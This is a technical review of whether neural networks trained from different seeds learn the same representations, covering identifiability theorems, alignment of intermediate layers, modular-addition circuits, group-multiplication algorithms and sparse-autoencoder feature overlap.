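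No dataset can contain every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, while a dataset of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ of them. Training on broad data works because a network's output on a new text depends on its outputs on similar texts. That dependence comes from the architecture and the training procedure, which identifiability theory mostly leaves out. The appeal to broader data therefore works well for features that often occur separately in ordinary text or photographs, but for unusual combinations it also relies on the effects of architecture and training.

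### Does the seed matter less in larger models?

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between Pythia models with different seeds throughout training. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, the models' predictions moved apart, even though every model got better at predicting text. Afterwards the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. When the next token was infrequent, the models ended further apart than they had started. The trend with size supports the identifiability argument, but the largest model had only 410 million parameters.

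Other comparisons of smaller and larger models give mixed results. The first three rows come from D'Amour and colleagues, who compared ResNet-50 with a larger image classifier called BiT. The fourth comes from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), which reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT and estimates the variation that would remain with an unlimited test set. The last comes from *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train language models to solve programming problems.

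| Variation between seeds | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement between pairs on photographs of objects in unusual settings | 50.9% | 25.3% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy on pixelated images | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Standard deviation of accuracy on images with altered contrast | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Standard deviation of accuracy on paraphrases, BERT | 0.21 points | 2.08 points |
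| Standard deviation of accuracy on programming problems, 7 and 32 billion parameters | 0.7 to 1.0 points | at most 0.5 points |

All the BiT models also started from the same pretrained weights, whereas each ResNet-50 started from scratch, so the first three rows may understate how much the larger model would vary.

One explanation for the mixed results is that variation first rises and then falls as models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. One-layer networks always failed on the longer numbers, despite perfect accuracy on the training lengths. With more layers, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, and the share of runs in the successful group grew with size.

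If each run succeeds with probability q, the variance between runs is proportional to q(1 − q), which is largest when half of them succeed. Seeds therefore agree on tasks that nearly every run learns and differ most on tasks that about half of the runs learn. Increasing the model's size changes which tasks these are, so variation can disappear from one test and appear on another.

Recent results with larger models fit this picture. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models with 1.3 billion parameters whose benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even with the data in the same order, while their error in predicting Wikipedia text was relatively stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion parameters differed more in accuracy than any tested change to the data or training recipe could explain. All three wrote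 their reasoning entirely in Greek, as intended, but the share of questions on which they never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Some properties can therefore vary a lot between seeds while others hardly vary at all. Direct evidence about the very largest models is scarce because few groups can afford to train them from scratch several times.

### Which premise does the objection defeat?

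The objection shows that premise 1 doesn't hold for all inputs, so the argument can establish at most that well-trained networks share a representation of the kinds of input they were trained on.

Some of the evidence counts against premise 2 instead. Pairs of McCoy and colleagues' models agreed on only 93.1% of MNLI labels, and pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Juneja and colleagues found that their two groups of BERT models differed in accuracy on MNLI itself. These networks hadn't reached a common optimum even on familiar inputs, so their differences on HANS or pixelated images can't all come from the limits of the support.

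Premise 3 still holds, and it also predicts what happens on new inputs. If two networks satisfy the diversity condition but disagree about a new input, the error term (Lᵀ)⁻¹e(x) isn't zero, so the map A that relates their embeddings on the training distribution fails for that input. Networks that generalise differently therefore represent those inputs differently, which the theorem permits.

Most measurements of universality use ordinary photographs and text, so the narrower claim can still explain some of the measured similarity. It can't explain agreement on inputs for which the training data don't determine the output. Reizinger and colleagues' transformers kept the numbers of a's and b's equal after an impossible prompt, although the loss didn't reward this. If networks with different seeds share this kind of behaviour, the cause must be their architecture or how they learn.

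## Does the theory reach intermediate layers?

Even when two networks make the same predictions on every input, premise 3 relates only their last embeddings. Researchers have also found similar representations in intermediate layers, which have more computation between them and the output. If identifiability theory doesn't apply to these layers, it leaves much of the observed universality unexplained.

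The proof for the last layer works because the embedding is a linear function of the log-probabilities. An intermediate layer has no such linear relationship to them, and later layers can compensate for many changes to it.

### How much can a hidden layer change without changing the output?

The simplest case is a network with two linear layers. The first multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to give the hidden activations h = W₁x, and the second multiplies h by W₂ to give the output. As we saw earlier, we can insert any invertible matrix Q and its inverse between the layers, which changes h to Qh but leaves the output the same. This is consistent with premise 3, because h and Qh are still linearly equivalent. But premise 3 can fail when the hidden layer has more neurons than the task needs.

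Suppose each input consists of two uncorrelated numbers, x₁ and x₂, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct output is x₁. These three networks are all perfect:

| Network | Hidden activations | Readout weights W₂ | Mean squared activations plus squared readout weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (x₁, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Stretched | (10x₁, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 100 + 0.01 = 100.01 |
| Mixed | (x₁ + x₂, x₂) | (1, −1) | 3 + 2 = 5 |

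The stretched network is the plain one with a matrix Q inserted. In the mixed network, by contrast, both neurons carry the irrelevant number x₂, which the readout weights then cancel. No linear map can recover x₂ from the plain network, so the best linear fit from the plain network to the mixed one explains only a third of the variance. This couldn't happen with a single hidden neuron, because any x₂ in it would make the output wrong.

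Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived equations for every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network and found that the hidden layer was almost arbitrary. For a network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy, the researchers chose optimal weights that made the items' hidden representations form the outline of an elephant.

They also compared hidden layers by linear regression, the test that suits premise 3. How well one layer predicted another depended mainly on whether the networks carried irrelevant information, and much less on whether they computed the same function. The quality of a linear fit between hidden layers is therefore weak evidence about whether two networks compute the same function.

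### Which constraints remove this freedom?

Preferring networks that generalise well doesn't narrow the choice among the three networks above, because the output on a new input depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same in all three. Preferring networks that are robust to input noise doesn't narrow it either, for the same reason.

Noise in the weights does distinguish the networks. An error in a readout weight changes the output more when the hidden activations are large, and an error in the first layer changes it more when the readout weights are large. Braun and colleagues prove that, with suitable scaling of the noise in the two layers, the noise raises the expected loss in proportion to the sum in the last column of the table. The plain network has the lowest possible sum, 2. The only other networks with this sum are those whose hidden layer is a rotation or reflection of the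 plain network's, such as one with activations (0.6x₁, 0.8x₁) and readout weights (0.6, 0.8).

Minimising the squared weights of both layers, as weight decay encourages, also fixes the hidden layer up to a rotation or reflection. But unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the resulting geometry generally differs from the one weight noise selects. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different hidden geometries if one was trained with weight decay and the other with weight noise, even though each criterion determines a unique geometry.

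The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons to classify handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. Labels can stay the same while probabilities change, so this edit didn't preserve the predictions in the sense of premise 3.

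Other edits, such as adding neurons whose output the next layer ignores, preserved the network's outputs exactly, but they too changed which images had similar representations. Most of these enlarged networks got worse faster than the original when noise was added to their weights.

So in these networks, an optimal loss combined with a preference for small activations or weights can determine the hidden layer, but an optimal loss alone doesn't. Braun and colleagues call this preference an inductive bias, meaning a tendency of the training method to favour some solutions over others. If such a bias explains why hidden layers are similar, the uniqueness of the best predictor isn't enough to explain it.

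### What if the later layers are nonlinear?

With flexible nonlinear layers, we can insert any invertible function and its inverse, and the new representation may not be even approximately a linear function of the old one. Suppose a network represents its inputs as points spread evenly over a disc. A second network rotates each point around the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre, and its later layers rotate the points back, so the two networks have identical outputs.

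The best linear fit between the two layers explains 38% of the variance if the points at the edge make one full turn, but only 0.4% if they make ten. With ten turns, linear regression would show almost no similarity between the layers, even though no information has been lost.

The second network has to distort distances greatly to do this. With ten turns, some neighbouring points near the edge end up about 63 times as far apart as before, and others end up closer together by the same factor. This spiral would be impossible if later layers could undo only mild distortions.

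### The theorem for nearly distance-preserving layers

Nelson and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They split a network at the layer of interest into a function f, which computes the layer from the input, and a function g, which computes the output from the layer. They call g locally bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L if, for any two nearby points z and z′ in the layer,

‖z − z′‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖z − z′‖

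So g can stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. If L = 0, it preserves them exactly.

Now take two optimal networks with the same outputs, so that g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)) for every input. The proof has three steps:

1. If g′ never sends two points to the same output, we can run it backwards. The function T = g′⁻¹ ∘ g goes from the first network's layer to the shared output and back into the second network's layer, so T(f(x)) = f′(x).
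2. Each half of this trip changes distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, so T changes them by at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². If the first layer's points span a diameter Δ, no distance changes by more than (2L + L²)Δ.
3. A theorem from geometry says that a map that nearly preserves all distances lies close to a rigid motion, which combines a rotation or reflection with a shift.

The two layers therefore match up to a rigid motion, with an error for any input of at most

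c √(2L + L²) Δ

where c depends only on the number of dimensions. This is stronger than the last-layer theorem in one respect, because it rules out stretching and shearing as well as nonlinear differences.

Step 2 also requires each layer's points to fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The bi-Lipschitz condition limits only small distances, and we extend it to large ones by adding up small steps along such a line. If the points form separate clusters, each cluster could move or rotate on its own without changing any small distance. Nielsen and colleagues found this kind of rearrangement among image classes.

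The bound is very loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, and it grows with the number of dimensions. If later layers change distances by at most 1% (L = 0.01), the bound allows an error of 2.7 times the layer's diameter, which guarantees nothing. L must be under about 0.0014 for the bound to fall below one diameter. This is a worst case, and real errors may be far smaller, but the theorem can't explain why two trained networks agree as closely as they do.

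### Does the theorem apply to language models?

The theorem requires two optimal networks to have exactly the same outputs. Autoencoders trained on squared error meet this requirement because the best reconstruction is the average of all the originals compatible with the network's input, and this average is unique.

Nelson and colleagues also apply the theorem to GPT-style models and classifiers, treating the last embedding as the output. But premise 3 determines that embedding only up to an invertible linear map A, which can stretch the embedding.

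For example, suppose two models have last embeddings with f(x) = A f′(x), where A triples one coordinate, and in both models the layer before passes its values on unchanged. The later computation then preserves distances exactly in both models (L = 0), but the layers before it still differ by a factor of three in one coordinate. For these models, the argument supports a nearly linear relation between intermediate layers but not a nearly rigid one.

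We could avoid the problem by treating the centred logits as the output, because models with equal predictions have exactly the same centred logits. The unembeddings would then be part of g, so they too would have to preserve distances, up to a common scale. The logits would therefore have to be about equally sensitive to changes in every direction of the last embedding, which is a much stronger requirement than the diversity condition.

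### Can independent component analysis remove the rotation?

A rotation still mixes individual neurons. To undo the rotation without comparing the two networks, Nelson and colleagues use independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding a natural set of axes in a cloud of points.

ICA first rescales the cloud of points so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which removes any stretching. It then rotates the cloud until its coordinates are as independent of each other as possible, usually by making each one's distribution as unlike a bell curve as possible. If the points fill a square, ICA rotates the square until its sides line up with the axes. If another network represents the same inputs as a tilted square, ICA aligns that one too, and the two then match except for the order and signs of the axes.

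ICA fails if the cloud looks the same from every angle, as a disc does. If the cloud has clear enough axes, Nelson and colleagues prove that a small mismatch ε before ICA becomes at most Kε + K′ε² afterwards, where the constants K and K′ don't depend on ε. So in theory, ICA can remove nearly all of the remaining rotation.

### What did the experiments find?

Nelson and colleagues first tested the theorem on small autoencoders that compress each image of a handwritten digit into two numbers. Every weight matrix was orthogonal, so only the activation functions, which multiplied negative values by a leak factor α and left positive values unchanged, could distort distances. With three layers, the decoder's bi-Lipschitz constant is at most 1/α³, which is 1.37 for α = 0.9 and 64 for α = 0.25.

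The researchers trained 60 pairs of autoencoders with different seeds and dropped 11 pairs with poor reconstructions. As the decoder came closer to preserving distances, the error after the best rigid fit fell towards zero. The same happened when they trained separate autoencoders for each digit, so differences in how the networks arrange the ten digits can't be the main cause.

This fits the theorem, but changing α also changes how nonlinear the whole network is. At α = 1 the network is entirely linear, and an optimal linear autoencoder with an orthogonal decoder is unique up to a rotation or reflection in ordinary cases. The new theorem therefore isn't needed to explain the agreement at α = 1.

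They then measured larger pretrained models. These results extend the comparison of Pythia-160M and ResNet-18 in the first section with ICA and with two pairs of masked autoencoders, vision models that reconstruct the hidden parts of an image. One of those pairs combines models of different sizes. Errors are again shares of the diameter of the representation space:

| Pair | Best reordering of neurons | ICA | Best rotation and rescaling | Best linear map |
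|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, one pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, another pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

ICA achieved between 25% and 59% of the improvement that the best rotation brings over reordering, so it removed less of the rotation than the theory might suggest. Even this partial success is notable, because ICA finds each network's axes separately, while the other methods fit one network to the other.

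The Pythia and ResNet representations come from the last layer before the output, so they test the older, linear theorem. Only the masked autoencoders test the new one, because a nonlinear decoder follows their representations. Aligning two of these autoencoders with a general linear map leaves less than half the error that a rotation leaves, so their representations differ by substantial stretching or shearing. There should be very little of either if the decoder nearly preserves distances.

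The results are almost the reverse of what the theorems lead us to expect. A rotation does nearly as well as a general linear map at the last layer, even though the theory allows any linear map there. But a linear map does much better than a rotation at the intermediate layer, where the theory predicts a rotation. Part of the linear map's advantage may come from overfitting, since Nelson and colleagues measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the maps.

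### Do real transformers preserve distances?

Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the bi-Lipschitz assumption is hard to test. A test would have to find the worst distortion anywhere in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and sampling can easily miss it.

They argue instead that common training methods push networks towards *dynamical isometry*, in which small changes to a layer's activations produce changes of about the same size in the output. They cite earlier work that found this effect for weight decay, residual connections and some kinds of normalisation. If the output change is always within 10% of the size of the activation change, the bi-Lipschitz constant is at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. A constant that low would be remarkably good for a deep network, but even in three dimensions the theorem would allow an error of 13 diameters.

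Another part of the assumption is that later layers never merge two different representations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy this at every layer, for any countable set of inputs. But a later layer could still shrink the distance between two representations by a factor of a million, because this part of the assumption only requires them to stay distinct.

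There are also reasons to expect large distortions. A classifier should give two photographs of the same kind of cat nearly the same output, even if an intermediate layer represents their backgrounds very differently. An early block of a ResNet-18 produces about 200,000 numbers for a typical photograph, while the last embedding has 512. Unless the early representations occupy a much smaller space, later layers must merge some of them. Masked autoencoders are a better case for the theory because they have to reconstruct details.

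In a transformer, a token's last embedding also depends on the intermediate vectors of earlier tokens, so no function g can compute it from that token's intermediate vector alone. We could join the vectors of a whole text into one long vector, but for 1,000 tokens and a width of 768 it would have 768,000 dimensions, and the constant c would be enormous. The rigid motion could then mix the vectors of different tokens, whereas researchers normally look for a single rotation that works for every token. Texts are also discrete, so their representations are isolated points and don't fill a convex region.

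Even so, a single rotation seems to align intermediate representations surprisingly well in practice. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan F. (2026) studied a small two-layer transformer and nine Pythia-70M models trained with different seeds. The coordinates of their residual streams (the running vectors to which each layer adds its output) differed by what looked like a random rotation. A Procrustes map fitted on one batch of activations largely removed the difference. Nelson and colleagues' theorem describes this relation, but its assumptions probably don't hold here, so something else may have produced the rotation.

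### What does normalisation rule out?

One candidate is normalisation, which most transformers apply to the residual stream before passing it to each layer. A common version, RMSNorm, rescales every vector to the same length, √d, where d is the vector's dimension.

If all layers read and wrote the residual stream linearly, with no normalisation, we could apply any invertible matrix M to the stream and adjust the weights to compensate. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) proves that RMSNorm allows this only if M is a rotation or reflection combined with an overall change of scale.

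A stretch shows why. Suppose M triples the first of two coordinates, and ignore the factor √d:

| Vector | Normalised | Stretched, then normalised |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.95, 0.32) |

To compensate, the next layer would need a matrix that turns the last column back into the middle one. The first two rows force this matrix to be the identity, which fails on the third row. A similar argument proves the general case: the next layer can compensate only if M changes the length of every vector by the same factor, and only scaled rotations and reflections do that.

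Other architectures allow different changes to the representation. LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates, allows an additional shift that doesn't affect what later layers compute. Murphy and Brostow show that in a convolutional network that sets negative values to zero after each residual addition, the only changes allowed are reordering the channels and rescaling each one by a positive factor.

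This result considerably narrows the freedom to insert a matrix, but it covers only linear changes for which the weights compensate linearly. It doesn't rule out a spiral that several nonlinear layers undo. It also doesn't show whether two separately trained models agree. Suppose the directions for "dog" and "wolf" are 30° apart in one model and 60° apart in another. Because of normalisation, we can't dismiss this difference as an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but normalisation gives no reason to expect the angles to be equal.

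Combined with premise 3, normalisation constrains two models at the last layer. If they have the same width and predictions, satisfy the diversity condition and apply RMSNorm just before the unembedding, then f(x) = A f′(x), and both sides have length √d for every input. If the embeddings are varied enough, A must be a rotation or reflection to preserve all these lengths. This may help explain why a rotation did nearly as well as a linear map for Pythia-160M. Normalisation has no such effect in earlier layers, because no theorem establishes the linear relation there.

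Murphy and Brostow used rotations to carry steering directions from one model to another, and tested whether normalisation explains why this works so well. They replaced LayerNorm in a small vision transformer with a function that squashes each coordinate separately. The rotation still achieved as large a share of the best linear map's effect as before, so normalisation alone can't explain its success.

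One conjecture is that models trained on different views of the same world learn the same relations among concepts. If the inner products between all pairs of concept vectors in one model match those in another up to scale, the two sets of vectors can differ only by a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. This geometric result is correct, but the conjecture is circular as an explanation of universality unless something else explains why the models learn the same relations.

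## Do networks with the same behaviour share circuits and features?

A rotation that aligns two layers well doesn't show whether the networks compute in the same way. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out the algorithms inside networks, first claimed universality for features and circuits, which are smaller than layers. In their terms, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and a circuit is a connected part of the network that carries out a recognisable step. In "Zoom In" (2020), Chris Olah and co-authors made the speculative claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

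Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) recount in *A Toy Model of Universality* that Olah and co-authors found curve detectors in the early layers of many image models, and that the circuits behind these detectors were analogous too. If networks generally share features and circuits, what researchers learn from small networks should carry over to large ones; otherwise, they may have to analyse each model separately.

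"Analogous" is an imprecise word, and it's hard to say how similar two circuits in large image models are. Several groups therefore studied tiny networks that do arithmetic, where they could hope to work out the whole algorithm each network uses.

### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number. On a clock face the fixed number is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and co-authors found that a small transformer solves this task by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. If θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers, the network can use the identity

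cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

and a similar one for the sine. This requires multiplication, which the attention mechanism can provide.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and described another, the pizza, in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. The pizza network averages the two points on the circle, which gives

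cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) · (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2))

The midpoint's direction depends only on the sum of the angles, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to find which pair of opposite pizza slices the midpoint is in, and it can do this with absolute values instead of multiplication. For 10 + 3, the two points are at 300° and 90°. The midpoint between them is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, and doubling 15° gives 30°, which is one o'clock.

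The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it was 32.8% accurate, and with three circles it was 91.4% accurate.

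The two methods also leave different traces in the logits. For a candidate answer c, each circle contributes

- clock: cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)
- pizza: |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| · cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

so a pizza network's logits shrink when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. In the network with uniform attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, and the clock formula explained 75%.

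Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers with attention ranging from uniform to ordinary. As attention became more flexible, the learned method changed from pizza to clock, and in wider networks this change came at a higher level of flexibility. Some networks seemed to combine both methods, and many fitted neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circles in their input vectors.

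### Would equal predictions fix the circuit?

Clock and pizza networks give the same answers but different probabilities, because the pizza's logits contain an extra factor. The theorem about final representations therefore doesn't apply to them. There is also no best set of probabilities for them to converge on, because each input has one correct answer, just as each photograph had one correct label.

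Even if two networks made exactly the same predictions, they could use different circuits, so the theorem doesn't constrain circuits. The 59 numbers in these experiments form only 3,481 pairs. A network could store a table with an entry for each pair and look up exactly the logits that a clock network computes. The two networks' final representations would then be linearly equivalent, provided their vectors were varied enough, but the table network wouldn't place the numbers on a circle or add angles.

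If every layer of one network matched the corresponding layer of the other up to an invertible linear map, each layer would carry out the same step as its counterpart, apart from the change of coordinates, at least on the inputs we compared. But existing theory establishes only an approximate match between whole layers, and only under strong assumptions. Even a perfect match would not determine which neurons or attention heads carry out each step.

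### Are the clock and the pizza really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that they aren't. They studied groups of first-layer neurons that use the same circle. Before the ReLU (the step that sets negative values to zero), each neuron's value is approximately

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are fixed for that neuron. If φ = φ′ in every neuron, the values of the whole group depend on only two coordinates, cos θ_a + cos θ_b and sin θ_a + sin θ_b. These describe a flat disc, which is the pizza again. If φ and φ′ are independent, the group needs four coordinates and its values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neurons of this kind can't produce the clock.

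They then downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in such a group, and the values formed the same disc. Across hundreds of other networks, φ and φ′ had almost the same distribution with ordinary attention as with uniform attention. Only networks that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, rather than added or passed through attention, formed the torus. The disc is a linear projection of the torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either a common shape or a projection of it.

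This is good evidence that the supposed counterexample was weaker than it looked. But the evidence concerns the shape of the activations in particular layers, and the two networks from 2023 differed in other ways. Small changes to the two input vectors affected the logits almost identically in the pizza network (99% similarity), but much less similarly in the clock network (33%).

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for agreement at a more abstract level. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, under which several remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in a network narrows down the answer in a similar but less precise way, giving a set of answers that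 are all roughly right. The network combines these sets until one answer stands out.

This template covers clock and pizza networks, as well as networks without attention. The number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, in theory and in experiments. The template doesn't determine which circles a network will use, and the analysis treats the choice as random. Universality is easier to satisfy when the description is more abstract. At the most abstract level, all these networks add numbers modulo 59, which we already knew from their behaviour.

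### Which solution does a network choose?

The same pattern, a shared template with arbitrary details, appears in a broader class of tasks. In one such task, a network receives two shuffles of five objects and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible shuffles form a mathematical group called S₅. Modular addition is the same type of task, with turns of a clock hand in place of shuffles.

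Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for all such tasks. It relies on what I'll call matrix families, since the mathematical term, "representation", already has another meaning here. A matrix family assigns a matrix M(a) to each shuffle a, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The network

1. looks up M(a) and M(b),
2. multiplies them to get M(ab), and
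3. for each candidate answer c, multiplies M(ab) by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal of the result.

The total is largest for the correct answer because the product is then the identity matrix. If the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations, this is the clock algorithm.

S₅ has six basic families, apart from a trivial one that assigns 1 to everything. The simplest, the sign family, assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Two others use 4 × 4 matrices, two use 5 × 5 and one uses 6 × 6. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the sign family and one of the 4 × 4 families together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the remainder didn't increase the loss.

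The families a network used varied with the random seed. Across 50 networks with the same architecture, networks most often used two families, typically the same two. But some used more, some used the other 4 × 4 family or the 5 × 5 ones, and none used the 6 × 6 family. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports weak universality, in which networks share underlying principles, but not strong universality, in which they share the specific features and circuits.

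Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup for shuffles of five and six objects and arrived at a different algorithm. In their account, neurons answer simple questions about the result, such as whether it moves object 1 to place 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves object 1 to place k, and the second moves whatever is in place m to place 5. The answer is yes exactly when k = m. One neuron does this by adding two numbers:

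| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added if k is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number added if m is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when k = m. The ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed to detect them. Twenty-five questions of this kind, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any shuffle of five objects.

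Stander and colleagues had to work hard to understand why two teams had interpreted the same kind of network so differently. They concluded that even in a setting this simple, it is very difficult to be confident in an interpretation. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, credit a later paper by Wilson Wu and co-authors with reconciling the two accounts.

### One network with many explanations

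The variation between Chughtai and colleagues' seeds means that two networks can hold different circuits. Their disagreement with Stander and colleagues is a separate problem, because more than one explanation can fit the same network. A researcher could therefore explain a network and an exact copy of it differently.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how bad this problem can get. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

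Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two orders, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. In the first, they found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly when everything else was deleted. For each circuit, they then found an average of about 536 ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations.

In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could carry its intermediate values. To test a candidate, they replaced those neurons' activations with ones from a different input and checked that the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms, but both fitted perfectly, in 159 places in total.

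They repeated the searches on networks of different sizes, trained on various logic gates:

| Order of search | Explanations of the XOR network | Median, two neurons per hidden layer | Median, five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 45,543 | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 159 | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one in the other.

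These counts overstate how many different algorithms fit, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so it rules out few candidates, and a richer task should rule out more. When the researchers trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four, and then didn't change significantly. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the sparsest explanation also left more than one candidate.

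This makes claims of universality harder to confirm or refute. If two teams report different circuits in two networks, they may have picked different explanations from a set that all fit both networks. If they report the same circuit, that is weaker evidence of universality than it seems, because with thousands of candidates it may not be hard to find one that fits both.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

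Researchers can't search every circuit in a language model, so they often start by looking for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned collection. Each direction is supposed to be one feature, such as "percent signs" or "adverbs of frequency". There can be many more features than neurons because only a few are active at a time.

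Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the activations of a single language model. The two autoencoders in each pair saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They then matched the two autoencoders' features one to one to make the matched features as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it and its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46°) in both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back.

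Of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. Of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Adding more seeds reduced the proportion of unshared features slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a single run probably misses features that a researcher would want to know about.

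How much the seed matters depends on the autoencoder's design and training. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, and larger collections of features reduced it. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total size of the feature activations, was more stable than the newer type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest ones. Earlier work with the older type and smaller collections had found more than 90% of features shared on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss function, which has many local optima. They regard the features as a useful way to break down the activations, not a list of what the model really uses.

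This experiment uses only one language model, so it provides a baseline for comparisons between models, but the 58% or 70% of features that were not shared are not evidence about universality across models. If sparse autoencoders on two different models share 30% of their features, we need to know how many two autoencoders on one of those models would share before we can attribute the other 70% to differences between the models.

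### Do different seeds develop the same attention heads?

Attention heads are easier to compare because they are parts of the model itself. Each head controls how much a token draws on each earlier token. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help settle the meaning of ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for instance, such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated", which suggests food rather than an animal.

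Two attention heads in layer 3 of Pythia-14M, a six-layer model, appear to help it separate word meanings. Disabling them reduced this ability more than disabling other heads in the same layer did, and the difference was about a fifth of the intact model's performance. The heads were quite specialised, and one mostly attended to the previous word.

Rivière and Trott then repeated the search in nine more copies of the model from the PolyPythias collection, each trained with a different seed. Attention to the clarifying word rose most sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every copy, but the head that attended to it most strongly was in layer 3 in about half of the copies and layer 4 in the others. They disabled heads only in the original model, so they did not test whether the heads with similar attention patterns in the other copies have the same function.

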